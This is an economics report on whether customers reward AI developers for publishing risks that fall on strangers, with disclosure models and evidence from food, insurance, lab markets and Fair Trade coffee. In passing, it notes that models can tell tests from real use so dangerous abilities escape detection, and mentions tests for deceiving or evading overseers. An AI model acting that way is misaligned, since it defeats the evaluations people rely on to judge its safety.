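# Whether customers reward AI developers for disclosing risks that fall on other people

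## Why silence is costly when buyers bear the risk

Companies usually know more about their products than their customers do. Some publish what they know even when no law requires it, which economists call voluntary disclosure. A theory from the early 1980s predicts that sellers will publish nearly everything, because buyers will assume the worst of those who don't. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now hold a good deal of private information about their models, including how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Most of the people such an attack would hurt are not the developer's customers, so it is uncertain whether customers will reward a developer for being open about the danger.

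Suppose a firm is choosing between AI office assistants from two suppliers. Both products draft contracts and fix spreadsheets equally well, and they cost the same. One supplier has published its tests of how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and the results are only moderately reassuring. The other has published nothing on the subject. The firm's purchasing manager may well suspect that the silent supplier has something to hide, but this doesn't affect how well its product handles contracts or spreadsheets. The manager might still buy it for a small discount.

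### How unraveling works

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the theory with a box of apples. A shopper can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, but cannot look inside. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, the shopper should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying seven. If the seller says nothing, the shopper should conclude that the box is empty.

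With several sellers, the same reasoning leads them to reveal their quality one after another, best first, because buyers assume the worst of those who stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. For example, four suppliers might each sell an AI tool that answers tax questions. The tools differ only in how often they are wrong, and a wrong answer costs the customer a fine. A customer who knew the error rates would pay $135 a month for the best tool, $55 for the second best, $30 for the third, and $20 for the worst. The customer knows these four amounts but not which one applies to which supplier's tool.

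| Suppliers still silent, by the worth of their tool | What a customer will pay a silent supplier | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| $135, $55, $30, $20 | $60 | The $135 supplier |
| $55, $30, $20 | $35 | The $55 supplier |
| $30, $20 | $25 | The $30 supplier |
| $20 | $20 | Nobody |

While all four suppliers stay silent, the customer can't tell them apart and offers their average value, $60 a month. Three of them are worth less than that, so they have no reason to disclose. The best one loses $75 a month by staying silent, so it publishes its error rate. The average for the rest then drops to $35, and the supplier worth $55, which had been gaining $5 a month from silence, now loses $20 and publishes too. This continues until only the worst supplier is silent, and the customer can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

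Grossman's own result holds even without competitors. He considered a monopolist that will never deal with the same buyer again and so has the most to gain from misleading people. The seller can always prove its product's exact quality and collect the price a buyer would pay knowing that quality, so it will never make a vague statement that earns it less. Suppose it would make the same vague statement whether the quality were high or low. A buyer who cannot tell the two cases apart will pay something in between, which is less than the high-quality product would fetch with proof. A seller with the high-quality product would therefore give the proof, and buyers who hear the vague statement can infer that the quality is low.

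Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion by modelling a sales pitch as a game. A salesman can show or hide each fact he has about a product, but cannot falsify any. The buyer chooses a quantity *q* to maximise *θF*(*q*) − *pq*, where *θ* is the product's quality, *F*(*q*) rises with the quantity bought, and *p* is the price. Higher quality makes each unit worth more to the buyer, who then buys more, so the salesman earns a larger commission. As long as the buyer acts on whatever the salesman reports, the only equilibrium is one in which the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer treats any omission with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does better by omitting nothing.

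Milgrom also considered a version in which the buyer has time to absorb only some of the facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this, and assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the least favourable one presented. Readers of technical reports on new AI models can be in a similar position, because these reports can run to a hundred pages or more.

### What the argument takes for granted

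Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics of quality reporting, listed eight assumptions behind unraveling and called them "often strong". For AI suppliers they come down to roughly four conditions:

- The seller knows the quality of its own product.
- The seller can disclose it cheaply, in a form that buyers can verify.
- Buyers notice silence and draw the right inference from it.
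- Buyers' willingness to pay, meaning the most they would pay for the product, depends on the hidden fact.

AI developers do not fully know the risks of their own models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned that models can more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape detection before release. A developer may also prefer not to test for risks. Dranove and Jin gave the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish all of them. If customers cannot tell whether a silent supplier got bad results or never ran the test, silence is weaker evidence of danger than the theory implies.

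Disclosure cost is everything a seller loses by publishing, including testing expenses, legal exposure and any help it gives rivals. A modest cost is enough to stop the chain early. If publishing cost each tax-tool supplier $10 a month per customer, the two best would still do it. The $30 supplier would not, because publishing would bring in only $5 more than the $25 it gets by staying in the silent group. Jovanovic (1982), as summarised by Dranove and Jin, proved more generally that when disclosure has a cost, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose, so customers can't treat every silent seller as the worst one.

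Milgrom also assumed that the buyer could check whether the salesman had told the truth and whether he had kept anything back, an assumption Milgrom himself described as extreme. An AI customer has no comparable way to find out which tests a developer ran and left out of its report. Buyers also need to know roughly how good or bad products of that kind can be. Dranove and Jin noted that cigarette makers were all reluctant to publish the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the news would have discouraged people from buying any cigarettes.

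Economists have studied most of these complications at length but have given less attention to willingness to pay. Grossman ranked qualities by the price buyers would pay for them and assumed that no two prices were equal. He noted in a parenthesis that if two were equal, the buyer would be indifferent between the qualities, "so it does not matter to him which is the truth". Setting that case aside is harmless for apples, but not when the truth matters a great deal to someone other than the buyer.

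The result changes if the four suppliers' tools give equally good tax answers and the hidden fact is instead how much each tool would help a stranger make a biological weapon. A customer who gives no thought to strangers would pay the same for all four tools, say $60. The safest supplier would still get $60 if it published its tests. It therefore has no financial reason to leave the silent group, and the chain reaction of departures and falling prices does not start. In Milgrom's formula, the danger to strangers is absent from *θ*, and the buyer orders the same quantity whatever the salesman reports. Any disclosure cost, even a few hours of a lawyer's time, then gives the supplier a reason to keep quiet.

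Customers may correctly guess that the silent suppliers are the dangerous ones and still buy from them. Most real customers presumably care at least a little about strangers, which puts them somewhere between the two versions of the example. The rest of this report depends on how much they care and whether it affects what they buy.

Grossman argued that a seller who cannot prove its quality can offer a warranty instead, but this runs into the same difficulty. A buyer who would be fully compensated for a breakdown needn't worry about how likely one is, and buyers should treat anything less than full cover as a sign of poor quality. But the warranty compensates only the buyer, so an AI supplier that promises to refund customers for wrong answers reveals something about its error rate but nothing about weapons risks.

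### Buyers who bear the risk themselves

Unraveling works only moderately well even in the easier case, where the harm falls on the buyer, judging by markets in which people were buying their own food and medical care.

American salad dressing makers could choose whether to print a nutrition label until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory in the 1990s. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) compared labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones had none. Mathios took this as a sign that unraveling is an important force in markets.

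But the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, as Dranove and Jin pointed out, and the fattiest lost significant sales once the law required their makers to print the fat content. If shoppers had already assumed the worst of a bottle without a label, the figure could not have put them off. Perhaps they hadn't noticed that the label was missing, or had assumed that an unlabelled dressing was about average. Either way, makers of the fattiest dressings had been profiting from silence about a risk to the shoppers themselves, even though disclosure was cheap and credible.

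The record looks worse in health insurance. In *Competition and disclosure incentives*, Jin studied health maintenance organisations, American insurers that typically cover care from a set network of doctors and hospitals, and found that only about half released quality data through the National Committee on Quality Assurance, which collects it. Cost was not the main reason, because some plans gave the committee their data and then told it to leave the data out of any publication that named them. Jin also found less disclosure where competition was strongest, which she attributes to plans using disclosure to set themselves apart from rivals. Theorists have also shown that when two rivals both publish, customers can compare them more easily, and the resulting price war may cost both more than silence would. Competition alone may therefore not be enough to make AI developers disclose information.

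When health plan ratings were published, few people acted on them. Jin and Sorensen (2006), whose study Dranove and Jin described, estimated that published ratings led 0.7 percent of retired federal employees and other federal annuitants to choose a different plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person whose choice it changed, or $1.11 averaged over everyone in the sample. Most people stayed with the plan they had. An AI supplier that hopes its published safety tests will make customers switch to it is hoping for a stronger response than these insurers got from publishing information about the customers' own care.

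Field studies of this kind can't easily tell whether buyers misread silence or sellers had some other reason for it. Jin, Luca and Martin therefore ran a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender showed. The researchers also asked players what they thought the other side was doing, so that they could compare those beliefs with what the players did.

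Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were correct. Contrary to the theory, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback, so withholding bad news from them was a sensible strategy.

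The qualification about feedback seems to me the part of the result that matters most for AI, and it cuts both ways.

 

Customers of the tax tool get feedback whenever they are fined, and may learn within a year or two to distrust suppliers that don't publish error rates. Nobody gets repeated feedback on whether a supplier's silence about biological weapons was a bad sign, so even a customer who cared deeply about strangers could misread that silence and reward the wrong supplier.

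### Who bears the risks of AI

Bengio and colleagues sorted the risks of general-purpose AI by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. That is a sensible scheme for governments, but it doesn't separate risks by who bears them, which is the distinction that matters to a customer. A malfunction may be a wrong answer that wastes an afternoon of the user's time, or a loss of control over an AI system that endangers everybody. Malicious use includes both a faked photograph of one person and an engineered epidemic.

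Risks also differ in who suffers the harm. User-borne risk falls on the customer who buys or uses the product. Third-party harm falls on other people, some of them identifiable, like the person in the faked photograph. Catastrophic risk, a chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, falls on members of the public whether or not they buy the product.

Most of what outsiders know about a model's risks comes from its system card, a report that the developer publishes with the model. The card describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards (measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as filters and access rules). Coverage varies between developers.

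| Who bears the harm | Examples | What developers typically report in system cards |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Wrong answers, leaked data | How often the model invents facts; whether hidden instructions in a document can trick it into giving away private data |
| Identifiable other people | Victims of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), firms that criminals hack with a model's help | How often the model refuses harmful requests; how well it performs on hacking tasks |
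| The public at large | A biological attack, loss of control over an AI system | Tests of help with biological and chemical weapons; tests for deceiving or evading human overseers |

Whether a risk falls on the buyer or on other people depends on the customer as much as on the technology. If a hospital buys a model and the model gives a patient bad advice, the patient is a third party, but the hospital may be sued and have to pay damages. Criminals may use a model to hack a firm that subscribes to it. In cases like these, some of the harm reaches a buyer, which gives the buyer a selfish reason to ask about risks.

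Catastrophic risk is different because buyers, who could die in an epidemic like anyone else, can't protect themselves by refusing to buy. One subscription makes almost no difference to whether an attack happens, so even a customer who fears engineered pandemics has almost no reason to pay extra for the safer model if they care only about their own safety.

Developers still publish some information about catastrophic risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated documents that year on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law. Customers' self-interest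 doesn't explain any of this well. Their concern for other people might explain part of it, if they care enough to pay for it.

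## What changes when the harm falls on others

In the tax-tool example, customers' self-interest pushed suppliers to disclose risks. Whether concern for strangers can do the same depends on how much money customers would give up to spare strangers harm. The concern weight, α, is the amount a customer would give up to avoid one dollar of harm to strangers. A customer with an α of zero is indifferent to strangers, and a customer with an α of one minds a dollar of harm to them as much as losing a dollar.

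Let *v* be the product's value to the buyer, and *e* the harm to other people per unit sold, in dollars. A buyer who knows both will pay at most

*v* − α*e*.

For an AI subscription, *e* is an average over many harmless users and a few dangerous ones. If one subscriber in a million used the model for a cyberattack that cost its victims $20 million, *e* would be $20. These figures are invented, but Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations. If the seller publishes nothing, the buyer has to guess *e*, and the sensible guess is the average harm among silent sellers.

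When α is zero, as with the tax-tool customer who gave no thought to strangers, harm to others doesn't affect the price, and the seller loses nothing by staying silent about it. Researchers who are optimistic about markets have encountered the same problem. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) proposed governing AI through insurance, audits, procurement rules and investors' due diligence. They valued an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, and acknowledged that the expected return leaves out harm to others unless somebody explicitly adds it. They did not claim that market forces alone would protect society.

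### A worked example

Suppose many sellers each offer an AI assistant worth $120 a year to any buyer. The assistants differ only in *e*, which is spread evenly from $0 to $100. Each seller knows its own *e* and can prove it at a disclosure cost, *c*, of $5 per unit sold. Like Grossman's monopolist, each seller charges the most a buyer will pay.

A seller that discloses earns 120 − α*e* − 5. A seller that keeps quiet earns 120 minus α times the average harm among silent sellers. The sellers with the least harm gain most from disclosing, so there will be a threshold, *e\**, below which sellers disclose and above which they don't. Harm among the silent sellers then runs evenly from *e\** to 100, with an average of (*e\** + 100)/2. A seller exactly at the threshold gains as much from disclosing as it pays for it:

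α × [(*e\** + 100)/2 − *e\**] = *c*

The bracket simplifies to (100 − *e\**)/2, which gives

*e\** = 100 − 2*c*/α.

| Concern weight α | Sellers that disclose | Average harm among silent sellers | What a buyer pays a silent seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% (harm below $90) | $95 | $25 |
| 0.5 | 80% (harm below $80) | $90 | $75 |
| 0.2 | 50% (harm below $50) | $75 | $105 |
| 0.125 | 20% (harm below $20) | $60 | $112.50 |
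| 0.1 | None | $50 | $115 |
| 0 | None | $50 | $120 |

As buyers' concern for others weakens, disclosure falls slowly at first and then quickly. Halving α from 1 to 0.5 stops only one seller in ten from disclosing, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 stops everyone who still disclosed at 0.2. At 0.1, a buyer will pay $5 less for an assistant with average harm than for a harmless one, so even a harmless seller would only recover the $5 that disclosure costs. Customers could therefore have a real, measurable concern for strangers and still get no information about the harm.

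This model adds a variable to a standard one, which goes back to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the general version. A seller whose product is worth *x* discloses only if *x* is above a threshold *T*, where *T* − *c* equals the average value of all products worth less than *T*, and *c* is the cost of disclosing. Nobody discloses if *c* is at least as large as the gap in value between the best product and the average one. Replacing *x* with *v* − α*e* gives the formula above, and the gap becomes 50α.

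The closest published work is a model of carbon disclosure, *Climate conscious investors, carbon disclosures, and efficiency* (Agarwal and Suarez, 2024). In the model, investors count part of the social cost of a firm's emissions as their own, and firms can reveal their emissions at a cost. Only the cleanest firms do, and even they stay silent if the cost exceeds what a firm with no emissions would gain by distinguishing itself from firms that don't disclose. Real firms do seem to find the cost considerable. Agarwal and Suarez cite Bolton and Kacperczyk's finding that 12 percent of a large global sample of listed companies disclosed their carbon emissions.

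### What the assumptions do

The cut-off of 0.1 depends on the invented numbers. If harm ranges from zero to *H* dollars, nobody discloses once α falls to 2*c*/*H*. With harm of up to $1,000 a unit, the cut-off drops to 0.01, so very dangerous products need much less concern per dollar of harm for any disclosure to occur. Spreading the cost over more customers also lowers the cut-off. A report that costs $5 million a year comes to $5 per customer for a developer with a million customers and 10 cents for one with 50 million, which lowers the cut-off to 0.002 under the original harm range. This is encouraging for the largest developers, although some disclosure costs, such as legal exposure and help to rivals, probably grow with the business. Liability would also help, since a customer who had to compensate victims would behave like one with a higher α.

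Buyers in the example draw the correct conclusion from silence. Suppose they instead treat a silent seller as average, with harm of $50. A seller then discloses only if α(50 − *e*) is at least $5, so the threshold falls by half, to $45 at an α of 1 and $25 at an α of 0.2. Third-party harm gives buyers a motive for this mistake, because people don't like to think that their purchases hurt others. A model described on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) assumes this kind of wishful thinking about pollution. In the model, dirty firms stay silent, buyers believe that those firms' products are cleaner than they are, and the difference between clean and dirty seems too small to be worth paying for. As a result, the market for clean products and the reward for making them both shrink.

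Sellers may also not know *e*. Smith described a 1985 model by Dye in which some sellers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Suppose a quarter of the AI sellers never tested their models, and disclosure is free. Sellers with harm above about $67 can then stay silent, because buyers can't tell them from untested sellers. Half of the silent group is untested, with average harm of $50, and half has bad results, with average harm of $83, so buyers assume $67 for all of them. As long as disclosure is free and the concern weight α is above zero, the same sellers stay silent whether buyers care very little or a great deal.

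Firms can choose whether to test their products for risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that firms that are not liable for harm learn more about their products' risks if disclosure is voluntary than if it is compulsory. In their model, the information is valuable to consumers. If α is zero, however, a reassuring result about danger to strangers would not raise the price, so a firm would have no commercial reason to run the test or publish the result.

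*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models sellers with disclosure costs that outsiders cannot observe, and some of these sellers benefit from disclosure itself. This uncertainty can lead sellers to publish unfavourable news systematically. A developer whose researchers would resign over secrecy might benefit from disclosure in this way, and would then publish alarming results even if no customer rewarded it.

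In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) dropped the assumption that readers absorb a disclosure exactly. If readers are imprecise, a firm with a poor figure gains by publishing it, because readers will partly confuse the firm with better ones, whereas silence would mark it as one of the worst. Every firm may then disclose, even when disclosure costs money. They used this to explain why companies buy environmental and social ratings that critics call expensive and unreliable, since going without one is a bad sign. Customers surely read system cards imprecisely, so the standard model may well understate disclosure where concern is moderate. Where concern is very low, imprecise reading can't make disclosure worthwhile. In the worked example, the worst possible reading of silence costs a seller 100α dollars, so when α is below 0.05 no seller would spend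 $5 to avoid it, however buyers read the reports.

In the example, each buyer always buys one unit. Agarwal and Suarez instead let firms grow and shrink, and found that greater concern among investors can then raise or lower the number of firms that disclose. The number can fall because concerned investors charge polluting firms more, so those firms invest less, and a smaller firm gains less from paying the fixed cost of disclosure to get better funding terms. More disclosure does not necessarily reduce harm. Firms that start disclosing get cheaper funding, expand, and emit more, and this increase can exceed the cuts at firms that still don't disclose. In all the numerical examples Agarwal and Suarez tried, though, greater concern reduced total emissions.

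Assuming that harm is spread evenly mostly keeps the arithmetic simple. Some other distributions can produce more than one threshold, and Smith showed that sellers as a group prefer the one with less disclosure, though they would like no disclosure best. At an α of 0.2, the average price is $110 whether half the sellers disclose or none do, but those who disclose each spend $5 doing so. If AI developers could jointly commit to saying nothing about third-party harm, their customers' concern would cost them no more on average, and they would save the expense of disclosing.

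Finally, the formula treats *v* and *e* as unrelated, which is wrong if buyers take a frightening test result as a sign of a capable model.

### A catastrophe would hit the buyer too

An engineered pandemic could kill the purchasing manager as well as strangers, but the manager can't escape it by refusing to buy. The manager's only selfish reason to choose the safer supplier is the effect of a single purchase on the risk, which is tiny. As an invented example, suppose one subscription adds one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody, and each life is valued at $10 million. The buyer's own expected loss is a millionth of a cent, while the expected loss to all eight billion people is about $80.

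The buyer's own loss is about one eight-billionth of the loss to others whatever the probability, so self-interest is equivalent to an α of that size. A buyer who valued four relatives' lives as much as their own would count five times that loss. Even a faint concern for strangers, with an α of 0.01, is worth far more, at 80 cents. If a subscription were a thousand times as dangerous, the buyer's own loss would still be only a thousandth of a cent. Almost any reason a small customer has to pay for safety from catastrophic risk must therefore come from caring about other people. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) left the buyer's own exposure out of their model in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* because it vanishes as the market grows.

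The $80 figure is uncertain. An office that uses an assistant for spreadsheets will not build a weapon with it, so its subscription can only add to the danger indirectly, for example by paying for a more capable successor or by helping a careless developer outlast a careful one. Nobody can estimate such an effect to within several powers of ten. Many people would probably round 10⁻¹⁵ down to zero, which would reduce the $80 to zero as well.

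Large buyers differ from households in whom they answer for and in how much bargaining power they have. A government that cared only about its own 300 million citizens would value the same subscription's risk at about $3, an α of nearly 0.04. A ministry with half a million seats can also make publication a condition of its contract, whereas one household's threat to leave will not change what a developer publishes. The developer's revenue from the ministry may exceed the entire cost of disclosure.

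Coordination could do something similar for small buyers. If 100 million subscribers all moved to a supplier that added no risk, they would together remove a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe. Each subscriber would value that at a dollar, counting only the benefit to themselves, so each could rationally agree to pay 50 cents more for the safer product if the others were bound to do the same. Without the agreement, each subscriber's own move would reduce the risk by an amount worth only a millionth of a cent to them, so they would rather leave it to the others to move.

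### Buyers who act on principle

The buyer considered so far pays only for results, but many people return lost wallets or refuse to buy from companies they despise without estimating the effect on the world. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) describes such behaviour as a mixture of genuine altruism, concern for one's image in others' eyes or one's own, and material incentives. A buyer who thinks it wrong to give money to a reckless company will pay extra to avoid doing so, even if the purchase changes nothing. So will a buyer who enjoys the feeling of having done good, which economists call warm glow.

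For these buyers the 10⁻¹⁵ doesn't matter, and α can be large even when their effect on the world is tiny. But such buyers may not be common. In October 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American consumers about carbon emissions, non-recyclable waste, animal welfare or low wages. They asked what people would pay to reduce their own contribution to the problem, both when this reduced the total by the same amount and when it left the total unchanged. Half would pay only if it reduced the total, and just 19 percent valued the two equally.

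The answers were hypothetical, but respondents also explained them. Purely principled arguments made up 16 percent of the explanations about waste and about animal welfare, 7 percent of those about carbon, and 0.5 percent of those about wages. Kaufmann and colleagues suggested that people reason this way more often when they have direct contact with the harm, as they do with rubbish and meat. If they are right, biological risk would be closer to carbon or wages, because subscribers to an AI assistant have no contact with a pandemic that may never happen.

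Buyers motivated by principle or warm glow may also give sellers less reason to disclose useful information. A calculating buyer wants to know *e*, but a buyer who wants to feel good may be satisfied by a long, reassuring safety report and pay the same premium whether the results in it are good or mediocre. A seller can then earn the premium without revealing much.

### When other buyers take up the slack

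A customer who wants to reduce harm to others faces a further discouragement, which Kaufmann and colleagues worked out. When a concerned customer cancels a subscription with a dangerous supplier, demand falls a little, the price falls very slightly, and some people who had thought the product too expensive now sign up. The effect on the price shrinks as the market grows, but the number of people who respond to it grows at the same rate, so their combined response does not vanish even in an enormous market.

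The share of the customer's restraint that survives is

*S′* / (*S′* − *D′*),

where *S′* is the extra quantity sellers supply when the price rises by a dollar, and *D′* is the change in the quantity other buyers want, which is negative. If sellers and buyers respond equally strongly, half survives. If sellers can expand and contract easily, nearly all of it does. If capacity is fixed, none does, because somebody else takes whatever the concerned customer gives up. A developer short of computing power would be close to this last case, since it could serve the next customer in the queue with the capacity that the departing one had used.

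A consumer who understands this will pay only for the part of a switch that other people don't undo, so the offset works like a lower α. In the worked example, buyers with an α of 0.2 get half the sellers to disclose. If other people undo half of every switch, the same buyers act as if their α were 0.1, and no seller discloses.

The offset can be complete when customers choose between two products that differ only in the harm they do. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that there is always an equilibrium in which the clean and dirty products sell at the same price, even though all the buyers care about the harm. If everyone else buys whichever product is cheaper, a concerned buyer who switches to the clean one raises its price slightly, which pushes somebody else to the dirty one. Total harm stays the same, so the concerned buyer sees no point in switching and also chooses on price. This is the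 only equilibrium when the products are similar enough, but when they differ greatly there can be another, in which the clean product costs more and the most concerned buyers pay the difference.

In the first of these equilibria, a company earns nothing by proving that its product is the clean one, just as when α is zero. An observer who saw no premium for safety would wrongly conclude that customers were indifferent.

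Not everyone reasons this way. In the survey, 54 percent expected a change in their own consumption to change the world's total one for one. Another 38 percent expected a smaller effect, and most of them expected none. Economists would call the first group naive, but these buyers act on their full α, which makes them better customers for a seller with good safety results. The questions were about things like fuel, meat and clothing, and nobody knows whether AI subscribers think about their purchases in the same way.

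The theory also suits fuel better than AI, because it assumes many small suppliers who take the market price as given, whereas a few frontier developers set their own prices. Kaufmann and colleagues expected the offset to work differently with powerful firms, and thought it might even reverse if today's purchases influence what a firm does later. For example, a developer that lost customers over a missing safety report could publish one with its next model, and the customers' restraint would then have had a larger effect than the lost sales alone.

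### A niche for concerned buyers

The worked example assumes that all buyers have the same α, but real customers differ. A firm can sometimes stay in business by selling to the minority who care about harm to others.

Besley and Ghatak (2007), in *Retailing public goods*, modelled this with one group of consumers who care about a public good, such as a cleaner environment or less child labour, and another group who are neutral. Each firm chooses a price and how much of the public good to supply with every unit sold. Competition then divides the market. Neutral consumers buy from firms that supply none of the public good and charge only what the product costs to make. Caring consumers pay more, and the difference exactly covers the cost of the public good. Neutral consumers are no worse off, and nobody has to persuade them of anything. Fairtrade is a familiar case, and had 18 percent of the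 British market for roast and ground coffee at the time.

The same thing could happen with disclosure. Suppose competition has pushed the price of a silent seller's AI assistant down to its production cost of $20. A few customers have an α of 0.5 and the rest have an α of zero. Sellers whose assistants cause almost no third-party harm can publish their results and charge $25 to cover the expense. To a concerned customer, the average harm from a silent seller's assistant, about $50, feels like a $25 loss, so it is worth paying $5 more to avoid it. Everyone else buys the $20 assistant from a silent seller.

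Unraveling stops there because a seller with harm of $40 gains nothing from disclosure. To win over a concerned customer, it would have to undercut the clean sellers by $20, which means charging $5 for something that costs $25 to make and document. The indifferent customers ignore disclosures. They set the price for silent sellers, and unlike the tax-tool customers, they don't lower it when the cleanest sellers leave that group.

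Frontier developers are few and large, and a published report is available to all their customers, so the niche may look different in their market. In another invented example, 200,000 customers care enough to switch to a developer that publishes, each would bring in $50 of profit a year, and publishing costs $5 million a year. The first developer to publish gains up to $10 million a year before that cost. If a second publishes and they split these customers equally, each just covers its cost. A third would lose money. So a small minority of customers can cover the cost of disclosure even when a developer's other customers are indifferent, but perhaps for only one or two developers. The health plans that used quality data to set themselves apart from rivals seem to have been in a similar market.

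Besley and Ghatak were careful about how much such a niche achieves. Caring consumers buy the public good only up to the point where

*f′*(*n*θ) = *m*,

where *n* is the number of caring consumers, *f′* is the benefit to one of them from a little more of the good, and *m* is the cost of supplying it. The best outcome for the group would count the benefit to all *n* of them: *n* × *f′*(*n*θ) = *m*. The market therefore supplies no more than voluntary donations would, because each consumer would rather the others paid. With some benefit functions the shortfall is enormous. If each person's benefit rises with the logarithm of the total, the market supplies the same total for a million caring consumers as for a thousand, although the ideal total is a thousand times larger. Warm glow raises the amount people buy, but Besley and Ghatak found that it left their results essentially unchanged.

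Safety information has the same weakness, since anyone can read a published report for free. A concerned firm could study a careful developer's findings about biological risk and then buy a cheaper product from a competitor.

Consumers who care about harm to others would all be better off if the firms serving them raised their standards together. But Besley and Ghatak showed that competition undermines any such agreement, because a firm can attract even these consumers by offering a slightly lower standard at a lower price.

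Customers also have to trust the developer, which could promise strict safeguards, charge for them, and quietly leave them out. Besley and Ghatak calculated that honesty pays only if the firm charges a premium of at least (1 − β + *q*β)/(*q*β) times the cost of keeping its promise, where *q* is the chance per period of catching a cheat and β is the weight the firm puts on next period's profit. If β is 0.9 and the chance of detection is 50%, the premium must be about 1.2 times the cost. If the chance is 10%, it must be about 2.1 times the cost, and fewer customers will pay it. Firms may therefore have reason to invite outside inspectors, a form of disclosure that is profitable because it makes their other promises believable. Safeguards against misuse are hard for customers to check, so a developer that hopes to sell to this niche needs inspectors more than a coffee company does.

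A niche of concerned customers may accomplish less in AI than in coffee. In Besley and Ghatak's model, contributions to a public good add up, so each bag of Fairtrade coffee helps some growers even if most shoppers buy another brand. Protection against catastrophe may depend more on the least careful developer. If every concerned customer moved to developers that publish their tests, a developer that published none would still sell its dangerous model to its other customers at much the same price, and someone who wanted help with a weapon could subscribe to it.

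## Whether shoppers pay to spare strangers harm

The values of α in the worked example were guesses, and lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 changed the outcome from most sellers disclosing to none. In laboratories, in supermarkets and on the roads, researchers have measured how people trade their own money or safety against harm to strangers. Taken at face value, the results imply an α above 1 for shoppers buying coffee and below 0.25 for some buyers of large trucks.

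### Laboratory markets

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a small laboratory market. Firms could make a product cheaply and harm an outsider, or spend more to reduce the harm, and consumers chose which kind to buy. Choices like these put limits on a buyer's α. Someone who pays $1 extra to spare a stranger a $5 loss must have an α of at least 0.2, and someone who refuses must have a lower one.

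In the Swiss laboratory market, many consumers and firms persistently avoided the harm, and the responsible product sold at a premium. So α was clearly above zero for many buyers, and a firm could earn something from it. But a laboratory market is tiny, so buyers can more easily believe that one purchase matters there than in the market for fuel.

The researchers then compared Switzerland with China. According to Weber's (2014) summary for a seminar, Swiss and Chinese participants showed the same concern for others outside the market, but harmful production within it was significantly more common in China. In both countries, consumers showed less concern than people making a comparable choice on their own, although the gap was much smaller in Switzerland.

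A person may therefore have a lower α when shopping than when dividing money with a stranger. Estimates of α based on donations are probably too high for predicting purchases. A developer that sells worldwide also can't assume that customers everywhere will reward it equally.

In *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*, Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2024) found that laboratory markets generally became more responsible when participants discussed responsible behaviour. The discussions also strengthened people's belief that others supported responsible trade. The effect shrank sharply when people did not have to take part, which may limit how far it applies to AI customers, who don't have to discuss biosecurity before they subscribe.

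Concern for strangers may also reduce sales without lowering prices. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2019) compared laboratory markets in which trade harmed a third party with markets in which it didn't. People traded less when trading did harm, but prices depended mostly on how the market was organised. An AI developer with a dangerous product might likewise lose customers without having to cut its price. That gives safer developers a reason to disclose only if those customers would buy a model with better safety results.

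Buyers' willingness to pay varies widely around the average. Stehr and Werner (2023), in *Making Up for Harming Others*, let some buyers pay after a purchase to reduce the harm it had done. On average they were willing to pay, but some never did, and the remaining harm was high. This looks more like Besley and Ghatak's market of caring and neutral consumers than a population with a single α.

### Fair Trade coffee

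People in a laboratory know that researchers are studying them, which may make them behave better than usual. For *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira therefore ran two experiments on ordinary shoppers in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, which shoppers scooped from bins. Fair Trade guarantees farmers a minimum price or a premium over the market price, and prohibits forced and child labour.

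Half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the coffee bins, and the other half used a label of the same size and colour that carried only the supplier's brand name. After four weeks the stores swapped labels for another four, and prices stayed the same throughout. The Fair Trade label raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10 percent.

In the chain's past promotions, sales of a coffee rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent off the price. A 10 percent rise in sales is therefore about what a 2.5 percent price cut, or roughly 30 cents a pound, would produce. The premium to farmers was 20 cents a pound over the market price. If shoppers were paying only for that premium, their average α was roughly 1.5, meaning they gave a farmer's loss more weight than their own.

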